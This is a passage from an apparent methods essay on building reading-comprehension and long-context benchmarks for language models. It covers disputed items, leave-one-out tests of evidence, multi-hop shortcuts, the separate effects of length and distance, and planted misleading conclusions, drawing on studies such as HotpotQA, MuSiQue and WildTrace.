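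Cai and colleagues compare the result to inattentional blindness, people's failure to notice something obvious while busy with another task. Their evidence is mixed. By their measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored the hidden condition in 9.4% of cases, which leaves about 14% in which it picked an event that contradicted the condition. Failing to detect the condition could cause either mistake, but so could detecting it and reasoning badly. When they stated the condition openly in another experiment, scores rose but stayed well below those for either question alone. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in handling two conditions at once, even when both are explicit.

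Cai and colleagues also measure consistency, the share of stories for which a model answers every question correctly (not its agreement across repeated runs of the same question). Gemini 2.5 Pro's consistency was 42.8%. They take the gap between this figure and its accuracy as a sign of unstable reasoning, but the gap alone doesn't show that. Stories have 3.34 questions on average, so errors that fell at random would leave only about 27% of stories without one. The model's errors were instead concentrated in certain stories.

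### When competent readers disagree

An author who keeps refining a distinction will eventually produce one that good readers dispute. One DetectBench puzzle comes close. A property administrator tells the police that he saw a man hurry down from the victim's floor, but can't say whether the man had entered her room. According to the official solution, the administrator had to be on that floor to see the man leave it, and from there he would also have seen whether the man entered her room, so he is lying and is probably the murderer. But someone on the stairs could see a man come down without seeing the victim's door. A model's answer may therefore be marked wrong even though it fits the story better than the annotator's.

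This also happens with false claims. Pham and colleagues asked a language model to write pairs of true and false claims directly from whole novels, and 11.5% of the 52 claims they checked were invalid, often because the "false" claim was defensible. One such claim was that the heroine of an *Anne of Green Gables* sequel turned down three suitors because she loved none of them. It was meant to be false because she did love one of them, but she had not yet recognised it, so a reader could reasonably say that she refused them for the reason given.

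A test writer can find such items by asking several readers whether each question has exactly one correct answer, and looking for questions where they agree that it does not. Wrong answers alone don't identify bad items, because they can also come from careless reading. The online participants in the *STARC* study got 19% of the questions wrong, so Berzak and colleagues asked other people whether each question had exactly one correct answer. All three judges said no for only 3.4% of the questions, compared with 18.3% for RACE. Participants in a laboratory answered 95.3% of the *STARC* questions correctly, which also suggests that most of the online errors came from careless reading.

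Those percentages are minimums, because requiring all three judges to reject an item misses many disputed ones. If half of all competent readers would reject an item, three judges will all reject it only one time in eight. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule for pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be grammatical. Each pair has 12 to about 20 judges, and a label counts as unsupported if at most half of them choose it. With 12 judges, this rule would flag an evenly disputed item about 61% of the time.

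For NoCha, a second reader of the same novel checked 152 labels and agreed with 148. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.96. This is reassuring for a test about implied facts, although the check covered only six of the books. The researchers also reviewed every pair and settled the unclear ones with the people who had written them.

A pilot with more readers helps to locate the fault. For each of their questions, Berzak and colleagues had 32 people guess the answer, read the paragraph and answer again. They revised a question if any of the following happened:

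- more than 60% chose the correct option before reading (the item is guessable);
- fewer than 50% chose it after reading (the question or its options are faulty);
- more than 95% chose it after reading (the item is too easy);
- more than 30% chose the same wrong option after reading (that option may be defensible).

The last threshold needs care when an item tests an implicit distinction, because the author made one wrong option tempting on purpose. If a third of readers choose "buying the Halcyon", the item may be ambiguous or may be working as intended. The author can find out by showing those readers sentences 3 and 5 and asking again. Those who change their answer had missed the distinction, but if any still defend "buying the Halcyon", the item is probably flawed.

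The ferry item has this kind of flaw. The passage doesn't establish that the town owns the Petrel, so a careful reader could argue that the council voted to buy the old boat and that the annex lists the repairs it will need. That would make "Buying the Petrel" a defensible answer. Changing "a list of repairs" to "a list of repairs to the town's own boats" rules out this reading without stating what the council decided. The versions remain minimal pairs because the change falls within the phrase that already differs between them.

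Using language models as judges is cheaper but risky. The 2026 paper on grammatical pairs warns that a model used for checking may favor the same sentences as the models under test, and so approve the items they already get right. The same could happen with implied meanings. If the judging model misses a distinction, it will report a sound item as mislabelled, and the author will delete one of the items the test most needs. When Cai and colleagues validated MixRea, they took the majority vote of several models and then reviewed 958 of the examples by hand. When models disagree about an item that depends on what a text implies, it is best to ask human readers.

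## Spreading the evidence through the text

Spreading evidence through a text makes readers combine its parts only if they can't settle the answer without each one. Placing two clues thirty pages apart makes them harder to find, but the item may still need only one of them. For example, if sentence 3 of the ferry passage said that the council voted to fund repairs to the old Petrel, readers wouldn't need to look for the annex, even if it came thirty pages later.

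A *leave-one-out test* directly checks whether each piece of evidence is necessary. The author removes one piece at a time and sees whether a reader can still answer. The table applies this test to the question "What did the council vote to pay for?", where the options are buying or repairing either ferry. Here, sentence 5 describes the annex as a list of repairs to the town's own boats, and this wording rules out buying the Petrel.

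| Text the reader gets | What the text supports | Is the answer settled? |
|---|---|---|
| All five sentences | Repairing the Petrel | Yes |
| All but sentence 3 | Buying the Halcyon or repairing the Petrel | No |
| All but sentence 5 | Something for a vessel that the text doesn't name | No |
| All but sentence 1 | Repairing the Petrel | Yes |
| All but sentences 1 and 3 | Repairing the Petrel, the only project left | In practice, yes |

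The item passes because readers need both sentence 3 and sentence 5 to determine the answer. But sentence 3 is necessary only because sentence 1 mentions another project that the council might have funded. If an editor cut the engineer's praise to save space, readers would need only one sentence to answer the question, even though the evidence was unchanged.

A reader who lacks sentence 3 can still guess between the two projects and be right half the time, so one correct answer doesn't prove that the sentence is unnecessary. The author should run the test over many items and compare the accuracy with what guessing would produce.

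### How readers skipped a step in HotpotQA

In 2018, researchers began building large benchmarks whose questions require evidence from several places in a text. The questions in MultiRC (Khashabi and colleagues, 2018) draw on several sentences of a paragraph. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has 113,000 questions meant to require several Wikipedia articles, with the sentences that support each answer marked. In its usual version, the reader gets ten paragraphs, two with the evidence and eight distractors that share words with the question.

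In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues built a model that could not combine paragraphs. It ran BERT separately on each of the ten paragraphs, produced an answer and a "no answer here" score for each, and kept the answer from the paragraph with the lowest such score. It reached 67.1 F1. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8, but on a different set of questions.

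One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve protects. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without using the other paragraph.

People could skip the step too. On 200 questions that link two articles through a shared name, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs. Another group, who lacked one of the two evidence paragraphs, scored 82.1. Min and colleagues then sorted 100 such questions by hand:

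- 27 needed both paragraphs;
- 35 needed one, because no distractor offered a rival answer of the right kind;
- 26 needed one, because part of the question was redundant (only one person founded Kaiser Ventures, so the reader can ignore the clause about modern shipbuilding);
- 8 had all their evidence in one place;
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

The second group includes the question about the actress who held a government position, which Jiang and Bansal recommend for its unspecific wording. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a position. Unspecific wording helps only if it also fits other people in the text.

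Better distractors only partly repair those 35 questions. From 50 candidate paragraphs for each question, Min and colleagues chose the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after training with similar distractors, still without combining paragraphs. Much of the first drop had therefore come from unfamiliar distractors, not from a need for the second paragraph. Adding more text did not solve the problem either, as the model scored 53.1 when given 500 paragraphs that included the evidence. Later researchers added whole false chains of reasoning to HotpotQA.

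*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) presents a general test for whether a model can answer a question without connecting its two supporting facts. In disconnected reasoning (DiRe), a model does not use one supporting fact to select or interpret the other. The tester runs the model twice, removing a different supporting fact each time, and keeps the answer the model scores higher. If that answer is right, the model did not need to connect the facts. The test can also cover a model's choice of evidence. If the model picks out just the remaining supporting fact in each run, it found the two facts separately. According to the paper, disconnected reasoning is only one way of failing to combine facts, so a model that passes may still combine them badly.

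### Composing questions without a bypass

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to keep bypasses out from the start. They built long questions from short ones:

1. Collect single-hop questions, with their paragraphs and answers, from five datasets based on Wikipedia. Drop any question that none of five trained models can answer even partly, since it probably contains an error.
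2. Find pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that occurs in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, so it can precede "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
3. Blank out that name in the second question ("Who succeeded ___?"). Discard the pair if a strong model still finds the answer in the text.
4. Have people write the combined question, here "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", and remove pairs that don't fit together. They removed 8%.

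Step 3 is a leave-one-out test applied to the question instead of the passage. A second condition is that the model cannot answer the short questions without the text. Joining more pairs produces longer questions, and a tester can use the saved short questions to ask about each hop separately.

Trivedi and colleagues explain with a small calculation why adding hops to a question without closing the bypass favours the shortcut. Suppose a model performs each hop correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can answer the last hop without the earlier ones with probability *r*. Reasoning through all *k* hops succeeds with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, while skipping to the last hop can succeed with probability *r*, however many hops there are. With *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, full reasoning is more likely to succeed than the shortcut on two-hop questions (0.81 against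 0.70) but less likely on four-hop questions (0.66 against 0.70).

The result was about 25,000 questions with two to four hops. The gap between people and models was three times as large as on earlier datasets, and a single-hop model scored 30 F1 points lower. *ConRAG* (2026), which uses the 2,417 answerable validation questions, counts 1,252 with two hops, 760 with three and 405 with four. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, including hard distractors.

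Trivedi and colleagues also released a version with about 50,000 questions, in which each answerable question has an unanswerable partner. They made each partner by removing paragraphs that a hop depends on. Because a text may state a fact twice, they removed every paragraph that mentions the linking name, not just the one the short question came from. Other test writers can use their leave-one-out versions as unanswerable partners in the same way. If sentence 3 is missing from the ferry passage, the correct answer becomes "the text does not settle it", and the two versions form a minimal pair.

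The filters rely on models from around 2020, so they can miss shortcuts available to newer ones. A current model probably knows who succeeded Nujoma without reading the paragraphs. An author should also test the combined question, not only its parts. One three-hop question asks what currency people use where Billy Giles died. The reader is meant to identify Belfast, then Northern Ireland, then the currency, but the name alone makes pounds a good guess.

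### WildTrace: finding the evidence before writing the question

A composed question joins facts that the benchmark's builders were the first to connect. WildTrace, which Chen and colleagues published in July 2026, instead uses connections that a document already contains. Its 214 documents are incident reports and works of fiction, some in Chinese, and are often hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

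Chen and colleagues cut each document into overlapping windows of about 25,000 characters. A language model extracted people, events, dates, quotations and the relations between them from each window, along with the supporting text. Chen and colleagues then used rules and models to propose links between records in different windows, keeping a link only if the surrounding text supported it. They searched the resulting network for seven patterns and wrote a question only after finding a supported trail of evidence. The table lists the patterns with invented questions about a longer version of the ferry story. The last column gives the average share of rubric points earned by the 18 systems tested.

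| Relation | What the reader must do | Invented question | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Find the one thing that meets several scattered conditions | Which boat needs repairs, lacks radar and lies at the north quay? | 71 | 70% |
| Comparison | Set two cases side by side on the same point | How did the reasons for the two delays differ? | 67 | 61% |
| Forward chain | Use each fact to find the next | Which vessel did the council fund? | 73 | 53–54% |
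| Temporal reconstruction | Recover the order of events told out of order | Did the engine fail before the engineer's visit? | 71 | 53–54% |
| Causal attribution | Gather the contributors to one outcome | What led to the engine failure? | 67 | 53–54% |
| Abductive inference | Find an unstated explanation for several observations | Why did the harbour master stop answering letters? | 65 | 53–54% |
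| Counterfactual | Work out what would have happened, and keep it apart from what did | What would the council have funded if the annex had listed boats for sale? | 67 | 49% |

The earlier comparison of two misunderstandings is an example of a trail. In a source of about 950,000 tokens, Jack Tanerton goes to sea and seems to have defied a clergyman's refusal, but his aunt had burned the letter that contained it. Much later, Mamie Lee comes home with a child and no proof of marriage. Her husband then returns with the certificate and explains that letters went astray. The two clue passages about Jack are almost next to each other, about 9% of the way through the text, and both are necessary. The three about Mamie lie between 80% and 82%. The reader needs Jack's passages to tell that someone suppressed the letters, and Mamie's to understand how the certificate cleared her.

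#### From 3,506 candidates to 481 items

Chen and colleagues started with 3,506 candidate questions and kept 481, or 13.7%. They numbered nine checks, which address four kinds of fault.

- **Unsupported answers.** Every fact in the answer must have support in the source and be relevant to the question.
- **Unnecessary evidence.** Removing any clue must leave the answer open, and no single clue may be enough alone. No sentence elsewhere may state the conclusion outright, and the clues must be far enough apart.
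- **Answers from memory.** Strong models must fail to produce the core of the answer without the document.
- **Unanswerable questions.** Strong models that receive all the clue passages must be able to answer, and must agree on the core facts.

Reviewers then read the source passages, the questions and the rubrics, and rejected or repaired the faulty ones.

The memory check removed about 1,330 candidates, 38% of those it tested, and other stages removed roughly 1,700 more. The most common faults included questions answerable from a single clue and plausible causal links that the text didn't support.

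In the single-clue check, Chen and colleagues reduced each answer to its core facts before testing whether one clue was enough to recover them, and other authors can do the same. If the answer also contained inessential details from other passages, a model given one clue would lose points for missing them, which would make the other clues look necessary.

Automatic checks of this kind can be too lenient. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional documents up to 2,303 pages long, generated its questions from summaries of several chapters. A language model then judged whether each question became unanswerable when any one chapter was missing. The generation process listed an average of 9.13 evidence pages per question, but the 194 human experts who went through the documents marked an average of only 2.30 in the final set. They marked a single page for 416 of the 1,519 final questions.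 Later rewriting may have narrowed some questions after the check, and the paper acknowledges that the check works on chapters and does not prove that the evidence set is minimal. A leave-one-out test on summaries is a quick first filter, but someone has to repeat it on the actual text.

#### What the scores say about the seven relations

The best system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 75.3% of the rubric points on average, which doesn't mean it answered 75.3% of the questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 followed with 72.6%, and the two scores' margins of error overlap. Stronger models have come out since, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the best score is probably higher now.

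The 21-point gap between intersection and counterfactual items remains when only the top six systems are counted. Averaging the results that Chen and colleagues give for those systems yields about 85% for intersection items and 64% for counterfactual items. The gap is only five points in documents of up to 128,000 tokens, where the top six scored 87.5% on intersection items and 82.4% on counterfactual items. In longer documents, they averaged about 84% and 59%. Each relation has only 8 to 16 items at each length, so the exact figures are uncertain, but counterfactual items seem to be harder mainly when the model also has to search a long text.

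The seven sets of items also differ in more than their relation. For example, a full answer to a counterfactual question has to cover both what happened and what would have happened, so a model has more to leave out. In a statistical breakdown of the individual scores, the relation accounted for about 3% of the variation, compared with 19% for the choice of model. The labels are fairly reliable, since two people who labelled 98 items without seeing the original labels agreed on 92. The labels help show where a particular model loses points, but the ranking of the seven relations is weak evidence about which kinds of reasoning are hard in general.

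### Separating distance, number of clues and length

In real documents, these three usually grow together, so a low score on long documents doesn't reveal which of them is responsible.

In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined how the number and position of evidence pages affect accuracy, using 1,124 questions about PDF files averaging 51 pages. Human annotators had marked the pages that contain the evidence. Accuracy dropped substantially as the largest gap between evidence pages widened, and as the evidence split into more separate clusters. It also tended to fall as the number of evidence pages grew, but less regularly. Whether the evidence came early or late in the document made no clear difference. Feng and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is combining evidence across long distances.

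The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it used different questions for wide and narrow gaps, and those with wide gaps may have been harder in other ways. Another of their experiments suggests that distance matters less. They gave four models only the evidence pages, which removed the gaps and all the surrounding text. Accuracy rose by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 11.6 for an openly available Qwen model. Also supplying the facts on those pages produced the largest gains for all four models and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy to 92.0%. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in reading tables and charts correctly. About a third of the questions have their evidence on one page, so giving the models only the evidence pages may have helped more on questions with scattered evidence than these averages suggest.

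Newer models seem to lose even less when they have to search. In *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of human-written questions about PDF files, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.7% when given only the evidence pages and 79.1% when given the whole document. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, scored 74.0% and 56.0%. Few of these questions cite more than one page, so the scores reflect finding evidence more than combining it. Sourati and colleagues also warn that several cited pages are "not proof that every cited element is necessary". Many benchmarks report the number of evidence pages, which measures spread but cannot replace a leave-one-out test.

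Lengthening a text can lower scores even when the evidence stays in one place. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, kept the evidence in one block and inserted filler between it and the question. They also asked the models to recite the evidence, to check that they could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B recited the evidence and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, about as often as without filler, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

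Du and colleagues then removed the other possible causes one at a time. They replaced the essays with blank spaces, so no content could distract the model, and accuracy still fell. They moved the evidence next to the question, with the spaces in front of both, and Llama still lost up to 20%. Finally, they blocked two small models from attending to the filler. With 30,000 blocked tokens, both models lost at least 7.9 percentage points on every task. This last experiment removed distraction but again placed the evidence far from the question.

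These effects were strongest in small models that are now old. GPT-4o lost nothing on simple sums when Du and colleagues added 30,000 blank spaces, and seven points on school mathematics problems. Current models may lose less, but a test author can't assume that the loss is zero, and so has to control for length. Four versions of one item are enough to separate the three factors:

| Version | Total length | Distance between the clues | Clues needed |
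|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 sentences | 1 sentence | 2 |
| B | 30 pages | 1 sentence | 2 |
| C | 30 pages | 20 pages | 2 |
| D | 30 pages | 20 pages | 3 |

The drop from A to B measures the effect of length, the drop from B to C the effect of distance, and the drop from C to D the effect of a third clue. For the ferry item, the filler could be other harbour records that don't mention a second annex. In version D, the annex could refer to "the boat at the north quay", and a sentence between the two original clues could mention that the Petrel is moored there. The author should place the clues at several depths in every long version so that the effect of distance can be separated from that of position. All four versions also need to pass the leave-one-out test, because thirty pages of records could easily repeat the answer by accident.

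### Planted or natural evidence

An author can write the four versions only by controlling the text, and this is the main reason to plant evidence. Jain and Velingker (2026) take that control to an extreme in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*. One task fills about 128,000 tokens with random strings of letters, and the model has to find the only run of five strings in alphabetical order. They can add eight decoys, each with a single pair out of order, and either scatter them or group them with the target. They can also use shorter strings, so that a text of the same length has more of them to search.

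In a related task, the model looks for a run of strings that contain certain letters. Jain and Velingker changed the request from one such run to all of them. The text still contained only one, so the correct answer was the same, but most models became much less accurate (Claude Opus 4.6 improved). The change affected how much of the text a model had to rule out, while the length of the text, the number of clues and their distance stayed the same. This kind of difficulty would be hard to isolate in a novel.

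A list of random strings has no meaning to understand, so a test built on one measures search and attention to rules. Planting sentences in ordinary prose tests something closer to reading, but the sentences can stand out, as the magic-number needles did. Evidence that is already part of the text matches the surrounding style. It also allows questions about motives and causes that develop over hundreds of pages, which would be hard to plant in a few sentences.

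Natural evidence is hard to obtain, as WildTrace's 13.7% survival rate shows. A test author can't move a clue to another chapter without rewriting the book, so the effect of distance can only be studied by comparing different questions. The source may also be in the model's training data, and a long document may repeat a supposedly necessary fact in a passage that nobody checked.

Planted evidence is therefore better for testing whether distance or the number of clues affects a model, and natural evidence is better for testing how well the model reads reports or novels. An invented story written as a whole, like the ferry passage, has some of the advantages of both, since the evidence belongs to the story and the author can still move or remove it. Long stories of this kind are hard to produce, because few people will write thirty pages of harbour records by hand. If a program writes them,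 the author has to check that the records contain enough detail to keep the two important sentences from standing out.

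## Building in a misleading intermediate conclusion

The ferry passage leads a hasty reader to conclude that the council paid for the Halcyon. An item with such a misleading intermediate conclusion has three parts:

1. Partial evidence that supports a natural inference. Here, this is the engineer's recommendation, the harbour master's agreement and the council's vote.
2. A later detail that defeats the inference. Here, it is the annex, which names the Petrel.
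3. A wrong option that records the inference, here "buying the Halcyon". This is the planted option.

Like the wrong options in *STARC*, the planted option shows which mistake a model made. *METER* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, similarly gives each wrong option a single type of error, such as reversing cause and effect, and requires the model that writes the options to explain why each is wrong but tempting. For "buying the Halcyon", the explanation would be that it follows from the engineer's advice and the vote, but sentence 5 rules it out. An author who can't name the sentence that rules out the planted option has probably written an item with two defensible answers.

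### Irrelevant additions and contradictions

Adding text to a passage can affect an item in three ways. For each one, the table shows a sentence that an author might insert after sentence 3 of the ferry passage.

| Added sentence | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry across the bay had new seats. | Irrelevant | Supports no answer to the question |
| The Halcyon's builders thanked the council for its interest. | Misleading | Makes a purchase seem likelier, but the correct answer stays the same |
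| The money paid for the Halcyon. | Contradictory | Leaves no answer that fits the whole text |

A contradiction makes the item invalid unless "the text does not settle it" is the intended answer. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests irrelevant additions and contradictions separately, using chains of rules such as "if X0 then X1". In one part, the prompt contains up to 128 extra rules about unrelated terms, and the answer remains "true". In another, an extra rule contradicts the second step of a five-step chain, and the correct response is to draw no conclusion. The contradiction concerns a middle step so that a model can't find it by comparing the rule's wording with the question. A test author can miss an accidental contradiction for the same reason, and so should check any added text against every step of the evidence as well as the final answer.

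### How to build a complete false chain

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, developed a method for adding misleading conclusions to existing two-hop questions from HotpotQA. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The method has six steps:

1. Split the question into two sub-questions. The first asks for the arena, and the second asks how many people that arena seats.
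2. Choose a modifier to change. A set of grammatical rules finds the thing that the sub-question asks for ("arena"), leaves it alone and selects a word that describes something else ("home"). Bhuiya and colleagues changed modifiers because changing the nouns often produced nonsense.
3. Replace the modifier. "Home games" became "playoff games". A language model suggested replacements for ordinary words, and filters removed those that were too similar to the original or too unlikely in the sentence. For names, GPT-4 invented another name of the same type.
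4. Generate a false chain from the changed question. GPT-4 wrote one paragraph in which the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and another in which that arena has room for 4,500 spectators.
5. Put the two false paragraphs in place of two ordinary distractors, so that the reader still gets ten paragraphs.
6. Check for contradictions. Bhuiya and colleagues read all 132 items in which they had changed an ordinary word and discarded 13. They also read 100 of the 547 items with a changed name and found no contradictions.

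The question still asks about home games, so the correct answer is the 3,677 seats of the Androscoggin Bank Colisée. A reader who overlooks the word "home" can reach 4,500 in two steps, each supported by the text. The misleading intermediate conclusion is the Maple Leaf Arena. A word in the question rules it out, whereas in the ferry item a later sentence of the passage rules out the misleading conclusion.

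The hockey example is also nearly invalid. Teams usually play some of their playoff games at home, so a careful reader could take the Maple Leaf Arena for a second home arena. "Away games" would have been a safer change, because no game is both home and away. An author who changes a modifier should choose one that can't apply to the same case as the original.

### What the false chains did to scores

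Four prompted models lost between 12 and 24 F1 points. The table shows their scores, followed by how much they lost when the false paragraphs formed a chain and when they did not. In the version without a chain, the paragraphs came from different false questions, so no shared name connected them.

| Model | Original items | With false paragraphs | Loss, connected | Loss, unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
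| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15 | 7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24 | 25 |

Bhuiya and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-4, with 250 items and connected paragraphs only. Its score fell by 7 points with two false paragraphs and by 14 points, from 91.1 to 77.0, with four. GPT-4 had written those paragraphs itself, so a test author doesn't need a stronger model to write paragraphs that mislead the one being tested. All five models have long been superseded, so the figures aren't estimates for current ones.

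Distractors that only repeat the question's words did not lower scores. On 2,000 items with articles added by AddDoc, Mixtral's score stayed at 58.0, and both Llama models scored about a point higher than on the original items.

The comparison of connected and unconnected paragraphs is less decisive. Three of the four models lost more performance when the paragraphs formed a complete chain, as expected if they were following the false reasoning. But for every model except Llama 2 13B, most of the loss remained when the chain was broken. Paragraphs that closely resemble the evidence therefore hurt performance even without a false conclusion to link them. The two conditions also used different questions, which may explain part of the difference.

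Another comparison suggests that the false chain matters somewhat more. In some items, all the false paragraphs answered only the second sub-question. For the hockey item, they would give the capacities of other arenas without linking the team to any of them. The prompted models lost 8 to 16 points on such items, compared with 12 to 24 on the rest. Longformer, an older kind of model that Bhuiya and colleagues had fine-tuned on HotpotQA, showed the reverse pattern, losing 24 points on such items and 20 on the rest. It may have relied more on finding an answer of the right type near matching words, so several rival answers would be especially likely to mislead it.

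Losses on misleading items also need a baseline, since a model can fail two-hop questions that contain no false chain. On 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions, Llama 2 13B answered both sub-questions correctly but the whole question wrongly 25% of the time. Another 11% of the time, it answered the whole question correctly but got at least one sub-question wrong, which suggests a shortcut. Its score of 44.2 F1 on the DiRe test, where a linking paragraph is missing, also suggests a shortcut.

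More elaborate prompting helped little. On one set of misleading items, Llama 2 13B's score fell by 16 points instead of 19 when it generated several answers and the most common one was used.

### Results for newer models

In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) tested newer models on a similar design. They took questions from MuSiQue, replaced the facts in the evidence with invented ones, and had a language model write one false chain for each hop. A three-hop question therefore has three false chains, one that goes wrong at the first hop, one at the second and one at the third.

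The false chains lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 from 62.0 to 57.3 and its exact-match score from 50.9% to 47.7%. The main results table lists 44.3% for the same model on the complete test, which would make the exact-match loss 6.6 points instead of 3.1. Either loss is much smaller than GPT-3.5's in 2024. Replacing the real facts with invented ones had lowered Gemini's F1 more, by 12 points.

The loss may be smaller because the model reads better, but the false chains may also have been easier to reject. Yun and colleagues had the model change the relation between two things, so a false paragraph might say where someone worked when the question asks where they were born. Bhuiya and colleagues changed a single descriptive word. A test author who wants a demanding item should keep the relation the same and change only a detail.

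Another experiment with MuSiQue questions found a far larger effect. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added different kinds of distracting text to 11 benchmarks. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 with no added text, 85.0 with a random document and 37.4 with a distractor that a language model wrote for that question. The same kind of distractor lowered DeepSeek-R1's score much less, from 80.0 to 67.2.

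Gemini's 50-point fall probably overstates how easily it was misled. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that would help a model answer, but a distractor that contradicts the evidence could pass that filter. A model that followed it would then lose a point on an item with no clear answer. The 2-point loss from random documents doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that text unrelated to the question does little harm on this benchmark.

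### A related experiment with economics problems

An added passage can do damage even if it doesn't support a definite false conclusion. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage, typically 37 words long, looked relevant but wasn't needed to solve the problem and didn't change the answer. The study tested problem solving rather than reading comprehension, but readers also have to decide which parts of a text matter.

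The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% on the original problems. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with it, and the exception barely changed. Models that reason at length by default lost 11.4 points, models with an optional reasoning mode that was switched off lost 12.8, and models without one lost 13.9. Differences this small could be due to chance. Akimitsu calls this a null result, not evidence that the groups are alike, so reasoning modes may still give modest protection. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points both with and without the passage, so the loss stayed the same.

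When the prompt asked for an explanation, adding the passage reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%. The share in which the final answer followed from the stated reasoning barely changed, from 86% to 85%. Most of the additional wrong answers therefore followed logically from reasoning that was already wrong. A misleading intermediate conclusion should produce the same pattern, but these figures don't show whether the models adopted an idea from the passage or whether it disrupted their reasoning in some other way.

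The loss was 17.6 points on the problems that a model had rated easiest and 6.1 on those it had rated hardest. Part of the difference arises because the models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems without the passage, so the passage could not lower their score on those. When Akimitsu excluded every problem that a model had never solved, the average loss rose from 12.6 to 17.1 points. Likewise, a misleading detail is informative only in an item that the model would otherwise answer correctly.

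### Wrong turns from association

In the ferry passage, the author plants the wrong conclusion, but a model may also supply one from memory. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* with a benchmark called EUREQA. Each question comes without a passage and describes a person or thing through a chain of up to five unnamed others, such as "Actor C", who stars in "TV Series D". In the hard version, each clue alone fits several candidates, and only two clues together identify one.

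Given two worked examples, GPT-4 answered 62% of the hard five-step questions correctly. Two doctoral students who could search the underlying database averaged 95% on a sample of 50. Li, Zhou and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4's errors and found that 80% began with a plausible but wrong intermediate answer. In one, GPT-4 took the "founder of a rocket company" to be Elon Musk, when the other clues pointed to Jeff Bezos.

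Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain these errors. The researchers kept only facts that ChatGPT accepted as true, and GPT-4 still scored 62% when the prompt included lists of candidates that contained the right answer. It was more accurate when the answer was similar in meaning to the names in the question, which suggests that it relied partly on association. GPT-4 is several generations old, the sample of errors is small, and the task tests recall more than reading.

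The Musk example is still useful to passage writers because the most famous match for a description makes a natural planted answer, and they don't have to write any false evidence for it. If a passage mentions "the founder of a rocket company" and later says that he started out selling books online, a reader who settled on Musk has to change that conclusion. Such an item depends on outside knowledge, however, so an invented equivalent is usually better. For example, the town could have a famous captain and an obscure one, with a late detail that fits only the obscure captain.

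### Misleading detective stories

Detective fiction has long used misleading conclusions, and its writers conventionally keep them fair by giving readers the clues to the real solution. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, suspicion falls on the victim's stepson, who needed money and disappeared after the murder. The killer is the narrator. His own account contains the clues against him, including a chair moved to hide a recording machine, but most readers trust him.

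Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, turned this convention into a measurement. They compare how often different readers name the right culprit as a story unfolds. A story is fair if it meets three conditions:

- a reader who makes the best use of the evidence does better than someone guessing among the suspects;
- a gullible reader, who accepts the obvious clues, does worse than someone guessing;
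- capable readers do better than the gullible one.

A language model served as the gullible reader. Averaged over the course of each story, it named the wrong culprit 64% of the time in Christie's Hercule Poirot stories and 34% of the time in Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories. People were right somewhat less often on Christie (66%) than on Conan Doyle (75%), but their advantage over the gullible reader was 33 percentage points on Christie and only 7 on Conan Doyle. Choosing stories by human score alone would therefore have favored the Holmes stories, although they separate careful from careless readers less well. The human results cover only 11 stories, so they illustrate the method but are weak evidence about how the two writers differ.

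Wagner and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a fair story can mislead. Stated in words, with all three quantities measured as uncertainty about the culprit, it is:

how far the reader is misled + how much the clues reveal ≤ how far the reader falls short of an ideal reader

A reader who is misled despite informative clues must have used them badly, which is what a comprehension test is meant to detect. Informative clues can't mislead a reader who uses them almost ideally. So if the best available readers keep choosing the planted answer, the problem is probably in the clues rather than the readers.

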